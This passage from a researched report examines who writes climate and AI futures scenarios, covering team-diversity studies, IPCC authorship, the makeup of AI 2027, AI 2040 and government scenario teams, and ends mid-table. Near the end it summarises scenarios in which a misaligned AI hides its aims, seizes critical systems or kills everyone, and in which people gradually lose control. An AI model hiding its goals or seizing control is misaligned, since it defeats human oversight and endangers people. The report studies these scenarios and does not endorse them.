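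The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary work teams. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They distinguish demographic differences such as age and nationality, job-related ones such as role and length of service, and cognitive ones such as personality and level of education. On average, teams that were more diverse in any of these ways performed slightly better, with all three correlations below 0.1.

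A correlation (r) of 0 between a team's diversity and its performance means they have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means they rise together perfectly. Diversity accounts for r² of the variation in performance, which is only 1% at r = 0.1. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This is about 53% at r = 0.1, compared with 50% at r = 0.

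In some earlier research, job-related differences had a slight advantage. Wallrich and colleagues report that van Dijk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 for these in 2012, compared with −0.02 for demographic differences and −0.01 for deeper ones. Neither of the last two was distinguishable from zero. Gaps this small are little help in deciding whom to invite. The kind of task seems to be a better guide. Wallrich and colleagues found more positive correlations for tasks that are complex or need creativity, a description that fits scenario writing fairly well, but few of even these correlations were substantial.

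Demographic diversity may also make it harder for a team to work together. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that members of demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort one another into "us" and "them". Hodgkinson and Healey wanted organisers to prevent this split.

These results count against the claim that diversity reliably makes teams much better at their work. A group's makeup could still matter for scenarios, because these studies measured things like productivity or innovation, not the range of people and possibilities a team considered. Ten engineers and a mixed group could get the same ratings for their scenarios and still leave out different people.

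### The missing experiment

*Improving scenario methodology* (Wright, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) introduces 18 papers from a journal's special issue on scenario methods. Most of the papers are case studies or proposals for improving the procedure. The editors invited comparisons between versions of the method, but their suggested topics did not include comparisons between groups of writers.

Such a comparison would be feasible. Wallrich and colleagues cite a field experiment in which student teams started real companies, and teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better. For scenarios, organisers could recruit AI specialists and people who work in welfare offices, hospitals and schools, then assign them by lottery to groups of six. Half of the groups would have six specialists, and the other half would have three specialists and three other people. Organisers can't randomly assign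 people's occupations, but the lottery would prevent the most open-minded specialists from all choosing the mixed groups. Every group would answer the same question, such as how AI could harm people in the country by 2035, with the same briefing, timetable and instructions.

Omissions would be the hardest thing to measure, because whoever writes the checklist of failure modes and affected populations has blind spots too. Several panels from different backgrounds could each write a checklist beforehand, and the organisers would merge these and add any plausible item that a group later came up with. Judges who don't know which group wrote which scenarios would then count an item only if the story describes it in enough detail to test a plan against it. They should score technical and social failures separately, since a mixed group may notice more of one kind and fewer of the other. They should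 also rate how well each group explains the dangers it includes, because otherwise a group could get the best score just by listing many of them.

The organisers should keep each member's private list of drivers, record the discussion and save the rankings. If a member lists wrongly refused claims but the finished scenarios leave them out, the recording would show whether that member never raised the idea or the others dropped it.

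The number of groups needed depends on how small an effect the organisers want to detect. Let d be the difference in average coverage between the two kinds of group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much coverage varies among groups of the same kind. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² groups of each kind. If d is 0.8, a large effect, they need 25 groups of each kind, or 300 people in groups of six. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, which would require 392 groups of each kind and 4,704 people, more than most funders would pay for. Nobody has measured the effect on coverage, but it could well be larger than the effect on general performance, because a welfare worker may know about failures that no specialist in the group has heard of.

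A cheaper first step would be to have 100 specialists and 100 other people each write a list of drivers alone, without any meetings. A computer could then combine the lists into thousands of imaginary groups and count the drivers each group would miss. This would test whether anyone in a group knows about a problem, but not whether the group would listen. If the mixed groups missed as many drivers as the specialist groups in this test, there would be little reason to pay for the workshops.

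## What happened in climate research, where the scenario writers have themselves been studied?

Climate research has a public database of scenarios, so outsiders can count what is missing from them. They can't do this with companies' scenarios, which are rarely published. Social scientists have also studied the people involved in climate scenarios.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Modelling teams, not the IPCC itself, write the scenarios, and the IPCC's report authors decide which ones to use. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC's mitigation group, which covers ways to cut emissions, put out a call for scenarios, and IIASA, a research institute in Austria, ran the database. According to IAMC's *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Database*, the call was broader than earlier ones and included national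 as well as global scenarios. But IIASA notes that most of the scenarios came from model comparison projects, in which several teams work on the same questions. The people who design such a project therefore influence what every team in it studies.

The teams use integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and emissions. Many of these models search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. For their assumptions about society, modellers usually turn to the shared socioeconomic pathways, five standard accounts of how population, the economy and politics could develop this century. Four of the pathways sit in the corners of a grid much like the one in a scenario workshop, and the fifth sits in the middle. One axis is how hard it would be to cut emissions, and the other is how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate. The pathways do cover inequality,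 which is the subject of one of the five. But in *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios*, a 2026 article in the journal One Earth, Pereira, Gibson and colleagues object that only one of the five describes a desirable future.

### Report authors and scenario writers

Carbon Brief, a climate news website, counted 721 authors of 90 nationalities for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. The United States had 74, and Britain and Germany had 45 each, so these three countries supplied about 23% of the authors.

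Nationality can be misleading, though. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera and colleagues, 2016) used the CVs of people who worked on the previous mitigation report to trace where they had trained and who had written papers with whom. Most had trained in the United States or Britain, although the official list showed a wider range of countries. *Who writes international climate change reports?*, also by Corbera, suggests that the shortage of scholars trained in the global South may be a structural problem that the IPCC cannot fix. *Narrowing the Climate Field* (Hughes and Paterson, 2017) found that a small group of authors and institutions dominated the same report.

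The scenarios come from far fewer places than the authors do. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, report the origin of 556 scenarios that fit the Paris Agreement's temperature goals and that divide the world into ten regions.

| Country | Models | Share of the 556 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | REMIND | 26% |
| Austria | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 23% |
| Italy | WITCH | 9% |
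| Netherlands | IMAGE | 7% |
| Belgium | POLES | 7% |
| United States | GCAM, EPPA | 6.7% |
| Brazil | COFFEE | 6% |
| Greece | GEM-E3 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | TIAM-ECN | 4.7% |
| Japan | AIM/CGE | 4.3% |

Two institutions produced 49% of these 556 scenarios, and European teams produced about 82%. Brazil is the only developing country in the table. One of the two institutions is IIASA, which also ran the database. Kanitkar and Jayaraman see this as a possible conflict of interest. The 556 scenarios are a little under half of the 1,202 the IPCC used, so the shares for the whole collection may differ somewhat.

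### The futures that critics found missing

Keyßer and Lenzen (2021), in *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, point out that economic output does not decline in any of the 222 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. They wanted the IPCC to consider degrowth, which means deliberately using less energy and material while protecting people's wellbeing, and accepting that the economy will probably shrink. Its supporters mostly propose it for rich countries.

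Keyßer and Lenzen used a simple model to compare 18 scenarios, all designed to give at least an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C in 2100. In their main degrowth scenario, world output shrinks by about 0.5% a year until 2040, and renewable energy has to grow 25-fold by 2050. In a scenario with 2.3% annual growth and about the same amount of carbon capture and removal, it has to grow 52-fold. But degrowth's advantage depends on their assumption that energy use and output will remain about as closely linked as in the past. In another scenario, where new technology largely breaks that link, the economy grows by 2.4% a year and renewable energy has to grow only 24-fold. Keyßer and Lenzen think such a break is unlikely, but somebody who disagrees has much less reason to mind that degrowth scenarios are missing.

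They also accept that degrowth faces enormous political obstacles, but they argue that researchers who leave it out as unrealistic help keep it unrealistic, because the public never hears of it and it goes on looking absurd. This fits the experiments in which people found familiar futures more plausible, though one could make the same argument for almost any unpopular idea.

A second missing future is one in which poor countries catch up with rich ones. Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, found that today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue until 2050 in all 556 scenarios. In those that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, income per person rises between 2020 and 2050 from about $3,000 to $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, and from $55,000 to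 $72,000 in North America. North Americans go from being 18 times as rich as sub-Saharan Africans to eight times as rich, but the absolute gap widens from $52,000 to $63,000.

Governments have treated some scenario results as instructions. The IPCC reported that emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in scenarios that meet the 1.5 °C target, and the decision text of the 2022 UN climate conference stated that meeting the target "requires" this cut. Kanitkar and Jayaraman object that the global figure hides which regions make the cuts. In the two models with the most scenarios, sub-Saharan Africa makes the steepest cuts during the 2020s.

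Pereira and colleagues also point to people whom the models can hardly represent. Many global models have a single average consumer for each region, so they can't show which households in a country lose from a policy. They also list gender, conflict, the quality of government and cultural values as poorly covered, and Indigenous knowledge as a remaining gap. Africa is the only region without an integrated assessment model of its own. The article is a review and a call for reform, and it does not test whether different writers would have filled these gaps. Some of its authors work at institutes that build the models, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

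### Is it the writers or their tools?

Some of the gaps follow from the mathematics. Suppose a model maximises the world's total welfare, and an extra dollar is worth 1/c to a person who consumes c dollars a year. The dollar then does ten times as much good for someone on $5,000 as for someone on $50,000, so the model would move money from rich regions to poor ones until everyone consumed the same. Modellers often prevent this with Negishi weights, which weight each region's welfare in proportion to its consumption. An extra dollar then counts for c × 1/c = 1 everywhere, so redistribution no longer raises the total. Kanitkar and Jayaraman report that most versions of the economic models involved use these weights, and that the weights freeze income inequality at its existing level.

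A team in Nairobi that ran the same software with the same weights would get the same inequality. But people chose those weights, usually because without them the model's optimal plan would include huge transfers of money that no government has agreed to. That choice is sensible if the aim is to find the cheapest way to cut emissions in the world as it is. Modellers from a poorer country might have thought a future with those transfers was worth describing.

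The Brazilian scenarios, about 6% of the 556, give a rough check on this. Kanitkar and colleagues found continuing inequality in all 556, so a team from the global South produced the same pattern as the Europeans. This is only one team, and it may have used the same assumptions as the others. But the result is consistent with a warning by Corbera and colleagues that adding authors from more countries may not widen the range of viewpoints much if they have had similar training and careers.

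Cointe and Pottier (2023), in *Understanding why degrowth is absent from mitigation scenarios*, come closest to showing why modellers left out a particular future. They examined how the modelling community works and how two of its models handle growth, which is an input in GCAM but is calculated within WITCH. They concluded that the teams could technically have considered degrowth scenarios but had coordinated their work around growth. The modellers treated growth as a "natural" driver rather than something policy could change, much as workshop planners treat a driver they regard as certain.

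So for degrowth, at least, the modellers' makeup, particularly their shared beliefs and ties, seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the software. But the teams also had a good reason to coordinate. If each team chose its own growth rate, nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the models or the assumptions. A community with different members would probably have coordinated too, though perhaps on different assumptions.

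Critics and modellers have since worked together. Kikstra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Downscaling down under*, used an Australian version of IIASA's model to write 51 scenarios, with economic growth ranging from 3% a year to −5%. The team included modellers from IIASA as well as Keyßer, Lenzen and Jason Hickel, a well-known advocate of degrowth. The team found that Australia would need to expand solar and wind power less by mid-century if income per person stagnated. A different mix of people used an established model to produce unusual scenarios, which is some evidence that makeup matters. But the team set out to model degrowth, and it is not surprising that people who want to write a particular scenario can do so.

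Kanitkar and Jayaraman, who work in India, also changed the method. They dropped the standard growth models and had energy use in all countries converge on 75 gigajoules per person by 2050. Germany would then have to reach net-zero emissions by 2039, six years before its official target, for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7 °C. Because both the writers and the method were different, we can't tell which one changed the result.

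In other cases, the tools seem to have held people back. Pereira and colleagues describe a project in which officials, businesses, researchers and civil society groups in seven regions of the global South wrote scenarios, which modellers then quantified. The link to global models still made it hard to get away from the dominant ideas about the future. Missing data is also a problem. Keyßer and Lenzen note that relationships estimated from past economies may not hold in a degrowth society, and no team could easily get round that, whatever its makeup.

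The IPCC's selection rules may also have excluded existing scenarios. To be included, a scenario needed an underlying model, projections up to 2100, coverage of at least energy and land use, and economic and population figures that past trends could justify. A scenario that shared the burden fairly but stopped in 2050 would have been excluded. Kanitkar and Jayaraman raise this as a possibility but do not name any scenarios that the rules kept out.

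The influence of funding is harder to determine. Pereira and colleagues write that the research is still largely based in and funded from the global North, but nobody appears to have separated the funders' influence from that of the researchers they pay.

### The modellers' replies, and what changed

The IPCC had already warned in its summary that the scenarios were not predictions, that most made no explicit assumptions about global equity, and that they "do not cover all possible futures". Some defenders add that the scenarios are realistic about economic and political trends. Kanitkar and Jayaraman answer that this realism is selective. The scenarios assume that countries will remove carbon dioxide from the air on an enormous scale, using still-speculative technology, but not that countries will end hunger. This criticism seems fair, because scenario writers who include one unlikely development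 need a reason to exclude another.

Some modellers have accepted part of the criticism. Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues write in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios* that assumptions about who gains and who pays are often only implicit. They offer a way to turn theories of justice into numerical requirements for a scenario. One of these colleagues, Keywan Riahi of IIASA, also co-wrote the One Earth article.

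According to CLICCS's *The Implications of Degrowth Scenarios for the Plausibility of Climate Futures*, the IPCC first discussed degrowth in its 2022 reports. Modellers have since produced three sustainable development pathways, including one without continued growth. A new comparison project, JustMIP, brings together teams from the North and the South and requires them to state which kinds of justice their scenarios address. Insiders had given the problem some attention earlier. The IPCC's 2018 report included a scenario by Arnulf Grubler and colleagues in which global energy demand falls by 40% by 2050 and living standards in the North and the South move closer together. Change since then has been limited, and *A broader landscape of post growth pathways* still describes sustainability scenarios as covering only a narrow part of the possible range.

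### What carries over to AI

The climate case suggests that an organiser who wants a wider range of AI scenarios should consider where participants trained, whom they work with and what assumptions they share, as well as their nationality. AI researchers from different countries may still agree on most things if they had the same doctoral supervisor.

The point about tools applies less well to AI scenarios. Most of them are prose, so a writer can include clerks who lose their jobs by adding a paragraph, without building a new economic model. If AI scenarios leave such people out, the software is therefore a less likely explanation than it was in climate research. The writers, their funders and the question their clients asked would remain possible explanations.

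AI scenarios have no common database, and no assessment body selects them. Anyone can therefore publish an unusual AI scenario without passing a test like the IPCC's, but no official body has to read it. The lack of a database also makes criticism harder. Anyone could check Keyßer and Lenzen's claim that none of 222 climate scenarios had a shrinking economy. But a critic of AI scenarios first has to decide which documents to count, and a defender can always reply that the critic overlooked one that includes the missing future.

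## Who writes the AI scenarios that governments and companies use?

Small teams at think tanks and research groups wrote several of the best-known AI scenarios, and many of the writers specialise in the risks of advanced AI. The teams usually also bring in outsiders to comment on drafts or play out a scenario in a tabletop exercise. Readers can learn a fair amount about the writers but much less about the outsiders.

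### AI 2027 and its successor

Five people wrote the story *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team says his earlier predictions about AI have held up well. Eli Lifland co-founded a website about AI, studied how to make AI systems robust, and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard and had held a fellowship in AI policy. Scott Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to rewrite the text in a livelier style.

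These are the team's own descriptions. None mentions work in economics, public services or a trade union, though each is only a sentence or two long.

The team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. They later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and technical AI work. The introduction gives no breakdown by country, gender or any other occupation.

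Even with feedback from a hundred people, there would be a 37% chance that none of them knew about a particular failure mode, if each were as unlikely to know about it as the engineers in the earlier example.

The AI Futures Project spent about a year on *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo is again one of the writers. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, also helped. Under the project's announcement on LessWrong, a Lightcone staff member wrote that several people at Lightcone had worked on the scenario for many months.

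*AI 2040* describes what should happen, and Collyns worried that groups writing this kind of scenario start to drop people who favour a different future. The forum discussion gives some evidence against this. Critics there argued for much tighter limits on AI research, and one of the scenario's writers replied that a stricter plan "might even be better" than the one they had recommended. But most of these critics already agreed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could end in human extinction. A reader of the project's blog raised a different kind of objection, saying that the scenario assumed American politicians would adopt the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028.

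### Scenarios written for officials

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote its scenarios mainly for policymakers. According to CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, its own team listed 25 drivers and cut them to nine. The team treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. They threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into ten storylines.

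The CFG team then sent drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. It excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation so that commercial interests would not affect the advice. In response to the experts' comments, the team gave one scenario two endings instead of one. CFG also asked them what was missing, but the team had already chosen the scenarios' drivers, and people who comment on a draft tend to improve what is in it rather than add what isn't.

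CFG names 18 of the 20 experts. It thanks Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, for contributing several experts but lists nobody with that affiliation, so the two unnamed experts may be from Concordia. CFG also acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented, partly because the work took so much of the experts' time. Some could not take part at the start, and others dropped out of parts of the process. The time commitment probably favours people whose employers pay them to think about AI, since a nurse or a benefits adviser would have to take leave to participate.

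The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, reports that about 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and da Mota worked on AI and national security.

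The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Intelligence officials might well have stayed away otherwise. But the rule also prevents anyone outside the room from checking whether the 30 included, for example, an expert on policing or only people who study weapons. The report's scenarios are adapted from a background paper that the participants received in advance, so the participants began with futures that somebody else had selected. They could comment on a draft of the report afterwards.

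In Britain, the Government Office for Science developed five AI scenarios to make policy more robust, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026).

| Scenarios | People involved | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Kokotajlo and colleagues, with feedback from over 100 people | Predict as accurately as possible |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | AI Futures Project, with help from Lightcone's staff | Recommend a plan |
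| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025) | CFG's team and 20 experts, 18 of them named | Help policymakers compare futures |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, with about 30 unnamed workshop participants | Prepare governments for security risks |
| Five British scenarios (2026) | Government Office for Science | Stress-test policies |

Several of these people helped with one another's scenarios. CFG's list of experts includes Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cass-Beggs and da Mota. CFG used a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 as one of its four models, and it used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Its staff also met regularly with other scenario writers in a study group that Convergence Analysis founded. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios.

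This is natural in a small field, and it probably helps the writers catch mistakes. But it means that an official who finds the same assumption in three reports should not count it as three separate opinions. If n equally reliable estimates have errors that all correlate at r with one another, their average is as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. At r = 0.5, three estimates are as informative as 1.5 independent ones. Nobody has measured r for AI scenarios, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

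### The views of 272 experts

An official who wants input from a larger group can use a survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The Delphi study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The researchers emailed people from a database of conference-goers, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two routes account for 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. The other 109 experts presumably came through targeted outreach and a public form where people could nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on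 AI governance and risk. A benefits officer who has spent 20 years correcting a computer's mistakes would not normally meet either condition.

Of the 211 experts whose region the study gives, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, or 79% in total. Another 17 were in Asia, 15 in Oceania and six in the Middle East. Three were in Latin America and the Caribbean and two in Africa, although these regions have about a quarter of the world's people. About 26% of the panel were women. Among the 227 whose employer is recorded, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at companies building the most advanced AI.

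For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations would carry on as they were, and once assuming that organisations would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

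The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changed. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, followed closely by concentration of power and false information. With precautions, five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and concentration of power (11%). AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones was at 9%.

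A panel of AI risk professionals, mostly men in North America and Europe, therefore rated environmental harm and inequality above misaligned AI in one of its two scenarios. That counts against the simple view that such people don't care about social harms. But, as in the Austrian Delphi study, other people had chosen the items they judged. Each expert also rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about. For environmental harm, 34 claimed expertise, the fewest for any risk, and people who specialise in a danger may take it more seriously than others. When all 272 experts could choose their three main worries from the full list, neither environmental harm nor inequality and unemployment was among the five most popular choices.

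The definition of catastrophe may also have favored the economic risks, because its threshold of $100 billion is low compared with its threshold of a million deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

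The panel considered AI users and people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, and thought that developers of general-purpose AI and governments bore most responsibility. The panel judged the information, finance and national security industries to be especially exposed, and hotels and restaurants much less so. Most of the people it considered most vulnerable had no chance to give their own ratings.

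Saeri and colleagues do not report whether women, or experts outside the West, answered differently, though they have published their data. Two Africans are far too few for a comparison. With 71 women and 184 men, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of about 0.39 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/71 + 1/184)) on a question that everybody answered. The severity ratings are harder to compare. If a quarter of the 34 people who could rate environmental harm were women, a difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, and few differences between men's and women's opinions are that large.

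### How the AI safety community spreads its ideas

Many people who write AI scenarios belong to the AI safety community or work closely with it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy examined how this community forms its ideas and passes them on. They trace its outlook to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future) and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

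Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways the community grows and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums and picks a career in order to reduce AI risk. The student ends up at an AI company, reading safety papers that colleagues post on the same forums. Other members join universities and policy organisations, so the community has people in many of the places that shape AI policy.

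*AI 2027* fits this description closely. Kokotajlo posted his 2021 scenario on LessWrong, Lifland became known partly as a forecaster, Larsen did research at MIRI, and the team planned to give out thousands in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But Ahmed and colleagues studied only one community, so their findings don't show that AI safety researchers are unusually closed. Economists also train their students in a shared outlook, recommend one another for jobs and hand out prizes.

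Money and friendship strengthen these ties. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news outlet Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their colleagues are often their friends or partners. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from within the same network.

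Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures another kind of separation, between AI safety research, which concentrates on controlling very capable systems, and AI ethics research, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and looked at who had written with whom.

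They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Random pairing would give only about 50%, since the two sides have similar numbers of collaborations. The links between the sides also depend on very few people and papers. Five percent of papers account for more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of same-side collaborations to 90.7%.

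The split in subject matter is less severe, as 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what people read, and many scenario writers never publish at these conferences. Still, an organiser who recruits a scenario group by asking AI safety researchers for names will probably hear of few people who study wrongful benefit decisions, because the two kinds of researcher seldom work together.

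### The case that a minority's values shape the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a well-known criticism of their own field. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines longtermism with two other beliefs: that humanity should explore becoming something more than human, and that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing.

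Cremer and Kemp argue that these values affect which futures count as disasters. One influential definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach the highest level of technology. Under that definition, a world in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would fall into the same category as extinction. Most people would presumably find this odd, and Cremer and Kemp cite some evidence that the underlying beliefs are unusual. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. In a 2007 survey of an association for people who want to enhance human beings, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

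Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their main argument is that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is dangerous to let a few people at elite universities, funded by billionaires, decide which risks everyone else should run. They want researchers to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, to recruit more varied colleagues, and to let the public deliberate on policies.

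The argument is more convincing for the distant future than for the next ten years. Someone who has never heard of longtermism can object to a machine that might kill everyone alive, and all five scenario projects in the table deal with the coming decades. Part of the criticism is also out of date. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field preferred research on safer AI to delaying AI, but *AI 2040* recommends a delay. Still, shared values could influence scenarios in less obvious ways. For instance, a writer might see mass unemployment as a side issue because humanity would survive it.

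Defenders of the community's habits mostly appeal to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, so waiting for academic reviewers makes little sense. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to work with someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. These are good reasons for a research team that has to react to each new model, but weaker ones for a scenario about 2035, because its writers can usually spare a few weeks to find people they don't already know.

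Others in the community are less satisfied. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Members of the community also disagree more than outsiders may expect. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than he had expected to standard views, such as the idea that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. In 2024, an anthology on global risk also reprinted Cremer and Kemp's criticism, so the field has not entirely ignored it. Seventeen interviews can't show how common dissent is, and people can argue about whether AI will take over without discussing who loses their job. Still, the interviews make it harder to predict a scenario's contents from its writers'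 membership in the community.

### How a scenario reaches a government or a company

Scenarios reach governments most directly when officials help make them. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the Ottawa workshop, a government foresight unit led two of the discussion groups, and security officials took part. Britain's government developed its own set of five scenarios. According to Aldane, officials are meant to use them to stress-test policies, and a policy that does badly may lose its funding.

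Scenarios also reach officials through other reports. A Canadian official who has never read *AI 2027* may still encounter some of its ideas in the work of Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who cite it. Such reports tend to leave out details about the original writers. The official would see a citation, but not that five people with backgrounds mainly in AI and forecasting wrote the scenario.

People also carry ideas into government. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) describes a speech to the European Parliament that echoed a warning by AI safety campaigners about extinction. Bareis and colleagues add that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who speaks publicly about such risks, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for AI in October 2024. Bengio has also recommended reading *AI 2027*. Cremer and Kemp point to a British think tank, the Centre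 for Long-Term Resilience, which passes on to the government the advice of prominent researchers on catastrophic risk.

There is less evidence about companies. Some sent people to the Ottawa workshop, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on the data or the conclusions. None of this shows that a company changed its plans. Government officials have hosted workshops, published scenarios and joined discussions, but it is also hard to find a policy that a particular scenario altered.

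Predictions might have influence even without a formal decision, though. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) argues that predictions help bring about what they describe. If a technology executive announces that AI will transform everything, people who believe it buy the product, and their purchases help make the announcement true. Véliz therefore wants people to ask who is making a prediction, what evidence they have and who benefits if others believe it. She also warns against accepting the questions that technology companies choose, such as who will win the AI race.

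Her argument is aimed mainly at executives with something to sell and fits independent scenario writers less well. These writers may gain attention and grants, but many are trying to prevent the futures they describe. A warning can also make its own prediction fail. If officials in Washington and Beijing read a story about a disastrous AI race and agree to slow down, the race never happens. But if each side concludes from the same story that the other is about to race, both may speed up. The writers would then seem to have predicted the race, even though their story had helped to start it.

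## Which failure modes and which people do AI scenarios leave out?

Together, the best-known AI scenarios cover most of the large failure modes that worry experts, but they cover people less well. Presidents, officials and company leaders make almost all the decisions in them, while other people mostly appear as workers who lose their jobs, voters who get angry or victims of an attack.

### Seven failure modes in four sets of scenarios

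*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* each tell one main story with side branches. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five scenarios.

The table below compares them on seven failure modes. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Gradual loss of influence means people hand over one decision after another until they no longer control what happens, without any single moment of takeover. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, alter and run the models.

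| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | One ending: AI kills everyone | The danger that the plan is meant to avert | Warns that humanity could lose control of powerful systems | *Take-Off*: the leading system hides its aims and controls critical systems |
| War between states | Arms race between the US and China | Deterrence backs up a US–China deal | *Plateau*: cyberattacks sour relations between major powers | *Open Frontier*: conflict in East Asia; *Take-Off*: an arms race as tense as the Cold War |
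| Concentration of power | Other ending: a small committee controls superintelligence | The plan spreads power more widely | *Big AI*: a few firms that even governments can't challenge | *Transformation Economy*: two American firms dominate |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Leaders hand decisions to AI, but within months | Slow progress is meant to keep choices reversible | *Big AI*: AI runs daily life, and some people feel a loss of agency | *Transformation Economy*: people overrule AI less and less |
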